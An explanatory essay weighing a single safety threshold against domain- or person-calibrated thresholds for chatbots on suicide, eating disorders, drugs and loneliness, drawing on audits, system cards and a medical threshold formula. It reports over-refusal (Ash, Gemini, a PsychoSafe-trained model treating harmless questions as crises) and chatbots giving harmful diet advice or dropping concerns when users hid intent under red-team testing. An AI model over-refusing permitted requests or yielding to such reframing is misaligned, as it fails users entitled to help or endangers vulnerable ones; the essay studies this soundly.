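# Should AI Chatbots Apply One Safety Rule to Every Sensitive Topic, or Match It to the Stakes of Each?

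## What a safety threshold is and where chatbots apply one

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions on almost any subject. People use them for work and study, and also to talk about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and loneliness. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) notes that a third of 2,028 people in a UK survey had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. The companies that make these chatbots have to decide when a chatbot should answer a message about a sensitive topic in full, when it should hold something back, and when it should decline.

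An adult who asks how little one can safely eat may be planning a religious fast or looking after an elderly parent who has lost their appetite. The same words may also come from an adult with anorexia who wants a number to get below.

A chatbot can answer with a figure and the reasons behind it. It can also answer in part, explaining why needs differ between people, describing the signs that someone is eating too little and suggesting a doctor, but leaving out the figure. (OpenAI trains its models to give as much help as is safe, and calls the result a safe completion.) Or it can decline, in one of two ways that are easy to confuse. In a refusal to assist, the chatbot withholds the dangerous information or help but keeps talking with the person. In a refusal to engage, it ends or deflects the conversation.

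### Two kinds of error

A safety threshold is the probability of serious risk above which a chatbot restricts or changes its answer. Wherever a company sets the threshold, the chatbot will sometimes give an unsafe answer, such as a calorie figure to someone with anorexia. It will also sometimes decline or deflect a request it could safely have answered, which is called over-refusal.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an invented example, 1,000 adults ask the question about eating, and 20 of them have an eating disorder. With a high threshold, the system might restrict its answer to 10 of those 20 and to 30 of the others. With a lower threshold, it might restrict its answer to 18 of the 20 and to 200 of the others. Eight fewer people would then get an unsafe answer, but 170 more would get a needlessly restricted one. Whether the lower threshold is better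 depends on how bad each error is, and most of the dispute over uniform rules is about this.

Chatbots differ widely in where they set the threshold. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, asking each question 100 times. Clinicians had already rated the questions by risk. On very-low-risk questions, the GPT-5 models always answered directly, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. On high-risk questions, Ash never answered directly, while the GPT-5 models did so in 34% to 79% of cases. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. An indirect reply can still be helpful, so the 5% figure doesn't measure how many people Ash turned away. At the very top of the risk scale, two of the three GPT-5 versions were as strict as Ash, so they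 told the extremes apart well. Their choice of threshold was apparent in the middle of the scale, where a question could come from a researcher or from someone in danger.

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes one safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports scores for the same model with and without the written instructions the company adds on its consumer website. The harmless rate below is the share of risky requests for which the model gave no harmful help. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests it declined to engage with.

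| Requests | Harmless rate, without → with instructions | Over-refusal rate, without → with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% → 100% | 0% → 0.45% |
| Disordered eating | 95.69% → 99.43% | 0% → 0% |

The trade-off is visible overall but small, and the test detected none for disordered eating. These results call for caution because the benign requests were clearly benign. An ambiguous question, like the one about eating, is harder, and a needlessly vague answer to it may not count as a refusal. Whether an answer counts as harmful also depends on who is grading. In some of the answers that Anthropic marked as harmful, the model declined an explicit request about illegal drugs and discouraged use, then added practical detail meant to reduce the danger. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative.

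A better model can also reduce both errors at once, because it tells the cases apart more accurately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims such an improvement for GPT-6 Astra. Some messages will remain ambiguous however good the model is, and for those the company still has to choose which error to risk.

### Where the threshold sits in a product

There is rarely a single threshold. Companies build safeguards in layers, and each layer has its own trigger.

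Developers first apply a safety threshold during training. In a December 2025 post on user well-being, Anthropic described using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers so that it learns to give more of them. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. The threshold at this stage is a tendency in the model's behaviour, not a written number, and developers find where it lies by testing.

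Developers then add a system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains different rules for different topics. Once a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise diet or exercise figures for the rest of the conversation, even to encourage healthier goals. On illegal drugs, it should give life-saving information, such as the signs of an overdose, but no protocols for taking them. If someone in distress asks for information they could use to harm themselves, Claude should withhold it and address the distress. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that the paragraph on drugs was new in this version and that Anthropic leaves important parts of the full prompt unpublished. A system prompt can also contain a general threshold. Anthropic's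 *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs Claude to decline only where helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm", which sets how serious the harm must be but not how probable.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that scan a conversation for signs of risk. Their threshold can be a numerical score above which the system acts. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers identify as breaking the model's safety training. In August 2025 the company admitted that some harmful content had got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and said that it was retuning the thresholds. Ash uses two classifiers in sequence. The first flags content broadly so that it misses little, and a slower one then checks what the first flagged. This eases the trade-off between missed risks and false alarms, but it takes more time and computing.

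A classifier can also send a message to a different model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5 for subjects such as cybersecurity, where it chose cautious settings and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. Although this case doesn't involve mental health, it shows that the threshold for flagging a message is separate from the response to the flag, two things people tend to confuse. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), when the same threshold was crossed, users of Anthropic's own apps got an answer from an older model, while software developers who accessed Fable 5 directly got a refusal.

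Crisis banners are the mildest layer. On Claude's website, a classifier can bring up a panel with helplines while the conversation continues. Under Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, the banner also appears for people who want to help someone else and for fiction that centres on these themes. A low threshold is easier to justify for a banner than for a refusal, because a false alarm does the user little harm when the answer stays intact.

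Age settings apply to the user rather than to individual messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from patterns of use, the age of the account and the user's stated age. If it estimates that they are, it limits content such as depictions of self-harm and the promotion of unhealthy dieting. When the estimate is uncertain, the account gets the stricter setting, because OpenAI would rather restrict an adult by mistake than give a minor the adult setting. Adults can remove the restriction by verifying their age. By August 2026 OpenAI had begun to offer a separate ChatGPT for Teens, for ages 13 to 17, though TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its automated systems can make mistakes. Anthropic instead requires users of Claude's website to be 18 or over.

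Because the layers work together, a test of one layer is weak evidence of how the whole product behaves. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without its system prompt and 94% with it. Anthropic ran both tests without the classifiers it uses in the live product.

The result also depends on how much of a conversation the system considers at once. Peart and her colleagues worked with three mental health support workers on scripts in which a user asks for everyday help and drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. When all five hints came in one message, four of the six models tested met the support workers' standard in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the same hints were spread over 21 messages, this fell to 3% to 6%. Two Claude models did much better, at 68% to 97% and 59% to 87%. A threshold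 that looks strict on single messages may rarely be triggered if people reveal their troubles gradually.

### What "the same rule" can mean

One rule for every sensitive topic can mean the same threshold, the same response or the same standard of testing, and a company could adopt any one of these without the other two.

Under a uniform threshold, a chatbot changes its response at the same probability of serious harm in every domain. If a 2% chance is enough to restrict an answer about self-harm, it is also enough to restrict one about dieting or drugs.

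A uniform response means that the chatbot does the same thing whenever the threshold is crossed. Companies disagree on what that should be, even for suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compared public policies as of February 2026. Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation if a prompt showed a high probability of self-harm or suicide. OpenAI's ChatGPT offered sympathy and calming exercises as well as a hotline. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be a harm. This objection applies to refusing to engage, but not to refusing to assist. The support workers in the study by Peart and colleagues wanted a more graded response, from gently suggesting support while continuing the task to pausing the task. Chatbots may not be able to make such distinctions. Common Sense Media,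 a non-profit that assesses technology for children, concluded in 2026 that a general-purpose assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen to or refer a teenager to outside help.

A uniform standard of testing would require developers to examine every domain with equal care, whatever rules they then adopt. Developers do not currently meet that standard. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic publishes scores on both single messages and long conversations. For disordered eating, it publishes scores only on single messages, and its experts review long conversations without scoring them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports separate results for self-harm intent, self-harm instructions, emotional reliance, and signs of psychosis or mania, but not for eating disorders or substance use. Testing matters because it can expose large faults. When OpenAI first built a test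 for emotional reliance from deliberately difficult cases, the existing model passed 51% of them and an updated model passed 98%.

Uniform refusal and uniform protection are different policies. Uniform refusal means declining requests on all listed sensitive topics by the same rule. Uniform protection means giving every condition safeguards as strong and as well tested as those for suicide, which need not involve refusing anything. A company could test long conversations about eating as thoroughly as those about suicide and still let its chatbot answer ordinary questions about nutrition.

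### Four domains, three positions

Suicide and self-harm can cause sudden, irreversible harm. A chatbot can contribute by giving information about methods, agreeing that a person's situation is hopeless, or missing a sign of danger. Self-injury without suicidal intent is a distinct behaviour, but it is associated with a higher risk of suicide.

Eating disorders cause harm more gradually, through restriction, bingeing or purging. Someone with an eating disorder can treat a target or a calorie estimate as a benchmark to beat, even if the chatbot offered it to persuade them to eat more.

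The danger of drugs depends on what a person takes, how much, and in what combination. Information can do harm by making drug use easier, but without it, someone who will take a drug anyway may not recognise an overdose.

Unlike in the other domains, a chatbot can harm a lonely person without giving any single dangerous answer. The worry is emotional reliance, a dependence on the chatbot that displaces other relationships or daily life, and it builds up over weeks of pleasant conversation. Peart and her colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising, although lonely people may just use chatbots more.

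Supporters of a single rule want the same strict protection for all these conditions, arguing that each can do serious harm. Supporters of a domain-calibrated policy want thresholds and responses to match the harm at stake in each domain. Supporters of a person-calibrated policy want the chatbot to respond to signs of severity, intent, age and vulnerability, whatever the domain.

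## The case for one rule across all conditions

Supporters of a single rule point out that chatbots have become much safer on suicide and self-harm but less so on other mental health conditions, even though people also die of eating disorders and overdoses.

### Where protection stops

The broadest evidence comes from *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!* (Schoene, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University study that tested chatbots' safeguards for 16 conditions. The safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression, failure rates reached 100%. The researchers were deliberately trying to make the safeguards fail, so these rates don't measure how often chatbots give harmful advice in ordinary use.

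Results also differed by model. According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, the most recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in the test each failed 81% of the time. Claude was the safest overall, though xAI's Grok did as well as Claude Sonnet. Schoene and her colleagues report six models in their abstract, while the university reports eight. The two counts may cover different sets, because the abstract refers to proprietary models and the university includes DeepSeek, which anyone can download.

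Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) had already reported a similar gap, from tests that weren't designed to break the safeguards. Common Sense Media researchers and Stanford psychiatrists wrote to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as teenagers with a range of conditions. They used teen accounts on all but Claude, which doesn't offer them. All four chatbots had improved at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm in short exchanges. With other conditions they often missed the problem, for example by giving diet tips to someone with symptoms of an eating disorder.

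A later round of testing complicates these findings. In 2026 Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that answers to 201 of the prompts should include a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. For those 201 prompts, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the following shares of answers that named a hotline.

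| Condition | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The gap in hotline referrals is still wide, but for eating disorders it nearly disappears if any crisis resource counts. After the launch, ChatGPT offered one in 83% of eating disorder cases and 88% of suicide and self-harm cases. It also generally withheld instructions that would facilitate either, Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fried that the testing did not reflect how the safeguards work in practice, and the company said its own, larger data showed hotlines appearing more often for users under 18. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of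 testing, so the launch may not have caused the drop in hotline referrals.

### Overlapping conditions

One argument for a single rule is that conditions overlap. A person with an eating disorder may also be depressed, and a depressed person may also be suicidal. A chatbot can respond only to what the person mentions. If its safeguards are weaker for dieting than for suicide, someone at risk of suicide who asks about dieting gets the weaker protection. Supporters conclude that the protection should be the same whichever problem the person raises, because they are in the same danger either way.

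Based on the hotline figures for depression, a teenager who described their depression but did not mention their suicidal thoughts would probably not have received a hotline number after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

The overlap between conditions is a good reason to look for signs of suicide risk in every conversation, but a weaker reason to respond the same way in all of them, because most people who ask about dieting are not suicidal. The reason is weaker when a smaller share of users are suicidal, and that share is likely to differ between people who ask about anorexia and people who ask about insomnia.

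A uniform response can also become less effective with repetition. Common Sense Media's experts judged that none of its 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one for 27 of them. The organisation doesn't count an unneeded referral as a failure in itself, but it worries that teenagers who see many of them may have stopped reading them by the time they need one.

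### Resistance to reframing

A chatbot that adjusts its answer to the topic or the user's purpose has to rely on what the user tells it. Some users will misstate their purpose to get an answer, and others will play down their symptoms, perhaps because they don't believe they are ill. If the chatbot accepts what they say, it relaxes its safeguards for people who may need them most. A single rule that applies regardless of what users say keeps those safeguards in place.

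Chatbots often accept such accounts. In the Northeastern tests, safeguards failed more often when the researchers hid the user's intent. In one of Common Sense Media's 2025 conversations, Meta AI raised the possibility of disordered eating after a tester mentioned sometimes vomiting after meals. When the tester replied that it was just an upset stomach, Meta AI dropped that possibility and suggested seeing someone about stomach problems. In 2026 a tester told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory but still recommended speaking to an adult.

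But a rule that never varies still needs something to trigger it, and the trigger may depend on the user's account. A ban on giving a particular kind of information applies whatever reason the user offers. A rule about how to treat people with eating disorders applies only if the system recognises that it may be talking to one. In the Meta AI conversation, the tester changed the chatbot's view of what the problem was. A strict rule for all mental health conditions would have failed in the same way, because the chatbot no longer thought that it was dealing with one. (The consequences of such mistakes depend on how often systems make them, which is a separate question.)

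Resistance to reframing also doesn't require the same rule in every domain. In the 2025 tests, once Claude had noticed a worrying pattern, it was quite resistant to changes of subject and to attempts to minimise the problem. Anthropic's rule on diet and exercise figures has the same aim. It applies in only one domain, but it lasts for the rest of the conversation, even if the user takes back what they said. The argument supports a rule that stays in force once triggered, and companies could write a different one for each condition.

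### Predictability and auditing

Supporters also value fixed rules because people can predict how they will apply and outsiders can check whether they were followed. Legal scholars have long debated when this is worth the loss of flexibility. In *Rules versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) compared a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with a law against driving at an excessive speed. The speed limit is a rule because lawmakers decide in advance what is forbidden, while the other law is a standard that leaves a court to decide afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they are more worthwhile when similar situations come up often.

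Chatbots face situations that recur unusually often. OpenAI has estimated that about a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On Kaplow's reasoning, working out the right response in advance would take little effort relative to how often a system would use it.

The drawback of a rule is that it also covers cases where it doesn't serve its purpose. Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because some annoy customers. The ban also keeps out quiet dogs. The restaurant may still do better with the ban than by letting staff assess each dog, if they do that badly. By the same reasoning, the case for firm rules in chatbots is strongest where chatbots are least able to judge individual requests well.

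In *Claude's constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, the company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It says rules make most sense when errors would have very serious consequences, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. *Claude's new constitution*, also from Anthropic, adds that bright lines make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

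Two of these circumstances favour extending firm rules beyond suicide. The Northeastern results suggest that chatbots' judgement about eating disorders and drugs is not robust, and that users can exploit it. But the harm from errors varies a great deal, both between domains and within them. A mistaken answer about how to fall asleep rarely does as much harm as instructions for suicide. Anthropic's criteria therefore support firm rules against certain dangerous answers in every domain, and leave room for judgement elsewhere.

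Kaplow's distinction also weakens the argument that firm rules should mean a single rule. He treated when to settle a law's content and how complex to make it as separate questions. A town can set one speed limit for its main road and a lower one near a school, and drivers can follow both. A company could likewise publish one threshold for eating disorders and another for insomnia, and auditors could check both. A single rule would be simpler to check and would leave the company less room to be lax in a domain that gets little attention, but predictability depends mainly on writing the rules down.

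Common Sense Media's audit shows that outsiders can test a policy that varies. Its psychiatrists sorted the prompts by whether they called for a crisis resource, and its testers then counted the answers that provided one. Testing is much harder when a company's threshold is unclear. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for an hour, on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's, and no parental alert arrived. They could only guess why, and suspected that alerts depended on weeks of account history. OpenAI replied that accounts needed to be linked for about three hours first, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

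### Lawsuits and publicity

Schoene doesn't see why companies should protect people with some conditions and not others. She thinks they could do for substance use and eating disorders what they have done for suicide. "Why are they not doing it? That's the big question," she told the university's news service.

Chatbots may handle suicide and self-harm better than other topics because companies respond to lawsuits and bad publicity. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their 16-year-old son Adam towards his death by suicide that April. OpenAI called the death tragic but denied responsibility. Several more lawsuits followed, and over the next year OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for suicide and self-harm. In earlier work, Schoene and Canca had found serious weaknesses in how chatbots handled these two topics, but most models withstood their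 new tests. If attention produced this improvement, the remaining gaps on other topics may be due more to a lack of attention than to lower risk.

The timing fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. OpenAI says it began training on self-harm more than two years before the Raines sued. And because suicide is both fatal and sudden, a company that set its priorities purely by danger might also have started there. Publicity is a better explanation for the long delay in addressing the other domains, though companies have begun to address some of them. Anthropic's instructions to Claude now cover disordered eating and illegal drugs. According to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would extend its parental alerts to disordered eating.

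Canca also said that some models in the Northeastern research were significantly more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which she considers obviously much more dangerous. Publicity doesn't explain this ordering either, since insomnia is an unlikely subject for a wave of lawsuits. It looks more like an accident of how developers trained the models, which would support testing every condition separately instead of assuming that safeguards for one carry over to another.

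Supporters of a single rule can use Canca's remark to argue for raising the protection for eating disorders to at least the level for insomnia. But she objected that the models were stricter about the less dangerous subject, and supporters of a domain-calibrated policy would object to that too. Both camps would strengthen the safeguards for eating disorders. They would disagree about insomnia, where a single rule would keep the strict safeguard and a domain-calibrated policy would probably relax it.

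### Protection without blanket refusal

Schoene and her colleagues ask for uniform protection rather than uniform refusal. They want companies to define categories of harm across clinical conditions and build safeguards accordingly. Each condition would get a safeguard as strong as the one for suicide, but the categories of forbidden answers would have to differ. For an eating disorder, a harmful answer might be a number that the person treats as a target. For postpartum depression, it might be advice on hiding symptoms from a doctor.

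Common Sense Media also applies one strict standard to a group of harms selected for their severity. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* lists five "Red Lines", harms that can be extreme and often irreversible for a child. They include facilitating suicide and self-harm, the use of dangerous substances and disordered eating. The bar is equally high for suicide and eating disorders, but ADHD is not on the list. Because a miss can be fatal, Common Sense Media prefers vigilance to precision, and it currently expects a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT fell short of 95% on three of the five Red Lines.

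Uniform refusal has existed in practice, at least on the topic of suicide. In a 2025 study, Gemini generally declined to answer even low-risk questions about suicide, according to a researcher interviewed in Harvard's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). The researcher suggested instead that chatbots might answer adults' questions up to a high level of risk and children's only up to a medium level, but should never answer very high-risk questions.

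Some campaigners come closer to defending refusal. "A real friend says no," said Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had tested ChatGPT's advice to teenagers, in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. He was objecting to dangerous advice, so a refusal to assist would meet his demand. In 2025 Common Sense Media went further and told companies to disable mental health support for teenagers entirely unless they could develop adequate ways to escalate, follow up and intervene in a crisis. Of these proposals, this comes closest to a blanket rule, but it covers only minors and applies only if companies can't develop those safeguards.

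Even with minors, the answers that Common Sense Media's clinical reviewers praised in 2026 withheld harmful help but continued the conversation. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old discussed an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to give her a minimum calorie figure or help her hide her behaviour from her mother. It also recognised her symptoms as signs of physical danger and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

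## The case for a different threshold in each domain

Supporters of a domain-calibrated policy accept that eating disorders and overdoses can kill, but they think the point at which a chatbot becomes cautious should depend on how much harm caution prevents and causes in each domain. Medicine has a formula for weighing the two.

### Deriving the threshold

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure what is wrong. Treatment helps a patient who has the disease and may hurt one who doesn't. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable the disease must be before treating is the better choice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calls their model one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but acknowledges that few doctors use it because its thresholds often look implausibly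 different from the ones they act on.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that can either answer in full or restrict its answer. Let p be the probability that the person is at serious risk. Let H be the harm that restricting prevents if they are, and B the harm that restricting does if they are not. (Medical papers use the letters the other way round, with B for the benefit of treatment and H for its harm.)

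The expected gain from restricting is pH, and the expected cost is (1 − p)B. Restricting is therefore better when

pH > (1 − p)B

which is the same as

p > B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on how large H is relative to B, as these invented values show.

| Harm prevented compared with harm done | Threshold |
|---|---|
| H = 99B | 1% |
| H = 4B | 20% |
| H = B | 50% |

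A company that applied this principle everywhere would set different thresholds in different domains, unless the ratio of H to B were the same in all of them. A company that used a single threshold of 5% would in effect be assuming that H is 19 times B for suicide, dieting and insomnia.

H is the harm a full answer does to a user at serious risk, and B is the benefit any other user loses when the answer is restricted. If the ratio of H to B differs between domains, a single threshold will serve some users badly. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of being at serious risk. In a domain where H is 99B, a full answer has an expected loss of 9.9B and a restricted one 0.9B, so a 20% threshold would allow the answer with 11 times the expected loss. In a domain where H equals B, a 1% threshold would restrict the answer, giving up an expected benefit of 0.9B to prevent an expected harm of 0.1B.

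The formula also applies to the earlier example of 1,000 adults asking how little one can safely eat. Preventing 8 unsafe answers justifies 170 needless restrictions only if 8H is greater than 170B, which means an unsafe answer must be more than 21 times as bad as a needless restriction.

### Severity is only part of the sum

H is the harm that restricting the answer prevents, not the severity of the condition. Suicide is more severe than loneliness, but it doesn't necessarily have a higher H, because restricting the answer may prevent little of the harm. A restriction protects someone less if they can find the same information with a search engine.

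B varies too. Withholding a minimum calorie figure costs most people little if the rest of the answer is useful. Withholding the signs of an overdose could cost a life. So the formula may well give a request for a calorie target as low a threshold as many requests about suicide, and it doesn't support weaker safeguards for eating disorders in general. (How clinicians grade the danger within each condition is a matter for the sections on the four domains.)

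If H is zero, restricting doesn't help the person at risk, so no probability of risk can justify it. If H is negative, restricting hurts that person as well, so it is the wrong choice whoever is asking. Likewise, even when a diagnosis is certain, a doctor should treat only if the treatment does no net harm. Saltz and Leibowicz worry that H is negative for refusing to engage with someone in crisis, though it can be large and positive for refusing to assist them. A company therefore can't choose a threshold for suicide before deciding what should happen when a user crosses it.

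The formula assumes that p and H are independent, which is a bigger problem in some domains than in others. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors define some diseases by the events that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot, and that the formula then counts the same harm twice. Emotional reliance presents a similar problem, since a company may define it as attachment that is already damaging someone's relationships or obligations.

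Their solution is to take the condition as given and ask how likely the bad outcome is without treatment. Treatment is worthwhile if that likelihood exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of bad outcomes it prevents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that restricting 100 lonely users does as much harm in total as one person sliding into isolation. If the restriction prevented half of such cases, it would be justified for users whose risk was above 2%. If it prevented only one case in 20, the threshold would be 20%. A company therefore needs to know how well its safeguard works before it can decide where to set the threshold.

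### Unequal errors in medicine

Medical staff often accept many errors of one kind to avoid a few of another. Ambulance crews at a crash can't always tell who has a serious internal injury, so they take many people to specialist trauma centres who turn out not to need one. They accept these needless transfers, which take up staff and beds, because a missed injury can be fatal.

The balance can also shift over time for a patient taking the same drug. Anticoagulants prevent blood clots but can cause serious and sometimes fatal bleeding. In the first three months after a clot in a vein, another clot is so likely that almost any rational patient without a condition such as active bleeding would choose treatment, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues. After three to six months, the risk of another clot falls substantially, and the decision to continue depends on whether it still outweighs the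 risk of bleeding. One rule for both periods would leave some patients unprotected or expose others to a risk of bleeding for little benefit.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains in a footnote that conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide are so rare that the company has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of them. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The rarity of a condition changes p, and therefore how often a chatbot crosses its threshold, but not where the threshold should be.

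### OpenAI's separate programmes

That post describes the best-documented attempt to build safeguards domain by domain. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. For each area, it wrote a guide defining the warning signs and the responses it did and didn't want. It also built a test, trained the model and measured the change. It chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not create a separate programme for depression because it reasoned that its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases.

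Both the definitions and the responses differ by domain. When a user says they prefer talking to ChatGPT over people, the model should stay friendly and encourage contact with others. When a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, it should take the fear seriously without confirming the belief, and suggest ways to calm down and people to contact. In 2025, OpenAI sent conversations about plans to harm other people to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

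The table shows the company's estimate of how many users were affected in a given week, and the share of responses that met its standards before and after the October 2025 update. Each test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Domain | Users in a given week | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50% → 97% |

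(The scores for emotional reliance are the 51% and 98% mentioned earlier, rounded down.) The older model did far better on suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had been testing for years, than on the two domains with new tests. Part of this gap may exist because OpenAI picked test cases that its existing models handled badly. Still, the older model had plainly not learned to respond well to delusional users, even though it did so with suicidal ones.

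OpenAI has since made the tests harder by having simulated users adapt to what the model says over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports the share of the model's messages that broke no safety policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% on mental health (psychosis, mania and delusions), 96.1% on emotional reliance and 90.1% on self-harm. The model it replaced had scored 96.7% on self-harm, a statistically significant difference, although OpenAI saw no corresponding rise in bad responses when it tried the new model on real traffic. The results show that a new model can get worse in one domain while staying about the same in others, which a company would be slower to notice with a single combined score. They don't show whether ChatGPT has improved since October 2025, because OpenAI warns against comparing scores across system cards.

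The same card explicitly describes different thresholds, though only for teenagers. OpenAI applies "more restrictive thresholds" to users it believes are under 18 where they face distinct or greater risks, including eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods. In the formula's terms, OpenAI judges that H is larger for a 15-year-old than for an adult. It has also added an eating disorder test for this age group, which it did not have in 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8% on that test, compared with 98.7% for self-harm. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported better results than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas tested for teenagers, with eating disorders among the largest gains.

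None of this shows that OpenAI's thresholds are right. It publishes no estimate of H or B for any domain, and the domain scores count unsafe responses, so a model could improve on them by becoming too cautious. The company's newer *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) partly addresses this with a test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Estimating B requires tests like this because most of the people poorly served by excess caution are having ordinary conversations.

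An outside evaluation supports some of OpenAI's account. Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies, and published the results in August 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as fiction and role-play about suicide. The threshold matters most in those cases, since almost any threshold would catch an obvious crisis.

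### PsychoSafe

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) present a second system in *PSYCHOSAFE*, arguing that a blunt refusal may prevent harm but still fail the person who asked. They grouped the risk categories of existing safety tests and chose five domains where the danger is acute and brief psychological interventions exist. These are suicide and self-harm, substance use, violence, weapons and sexual crimes, but not eating disorders or loneliness.

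In every PsychoSafe refusal, the model declines supportively, offers a small step the person can take, refers them to outside help and closes with a few encouraging words. The step and the referral depend on the domain. For suicide, the step comes from crisis methods such as safety planning, in which a person prepares for moments of danger. For substance use, it comes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. If a message involves several domains, suicide and self-harm take priority. Although the content varies, PsychoSafe does not set a separate threshold for each domain.

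The researchers tried two ways of getting an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to respond like this. One was a long system prompt, and the other was further training on about 7,000 examples whose answers came from 14 handwritten templates. A larger model then graded the responses to 500 risky requests, 100 from each domain. Its grades agreed moderately well with those of two human raters on a sample of 50 responses.

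| Measure | Original model | With PsychoSafe prompt | After PsychoSafe training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Referred to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Relevance to the person, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |

The original model already refused nine times out of ten, so the prompt helped mostly by improving its refusals. Training made the model almost always refuse and refer users to help, but its answers became less relevant. It treated some factual or harmless questions as crises, gave the wrong helplines, and sometimes mistook victims or witnesses of violence for people planning it. A company that wants different responses in different domains needs a model that can apply them selectively, and 14 templates were evidently too few to teach that.

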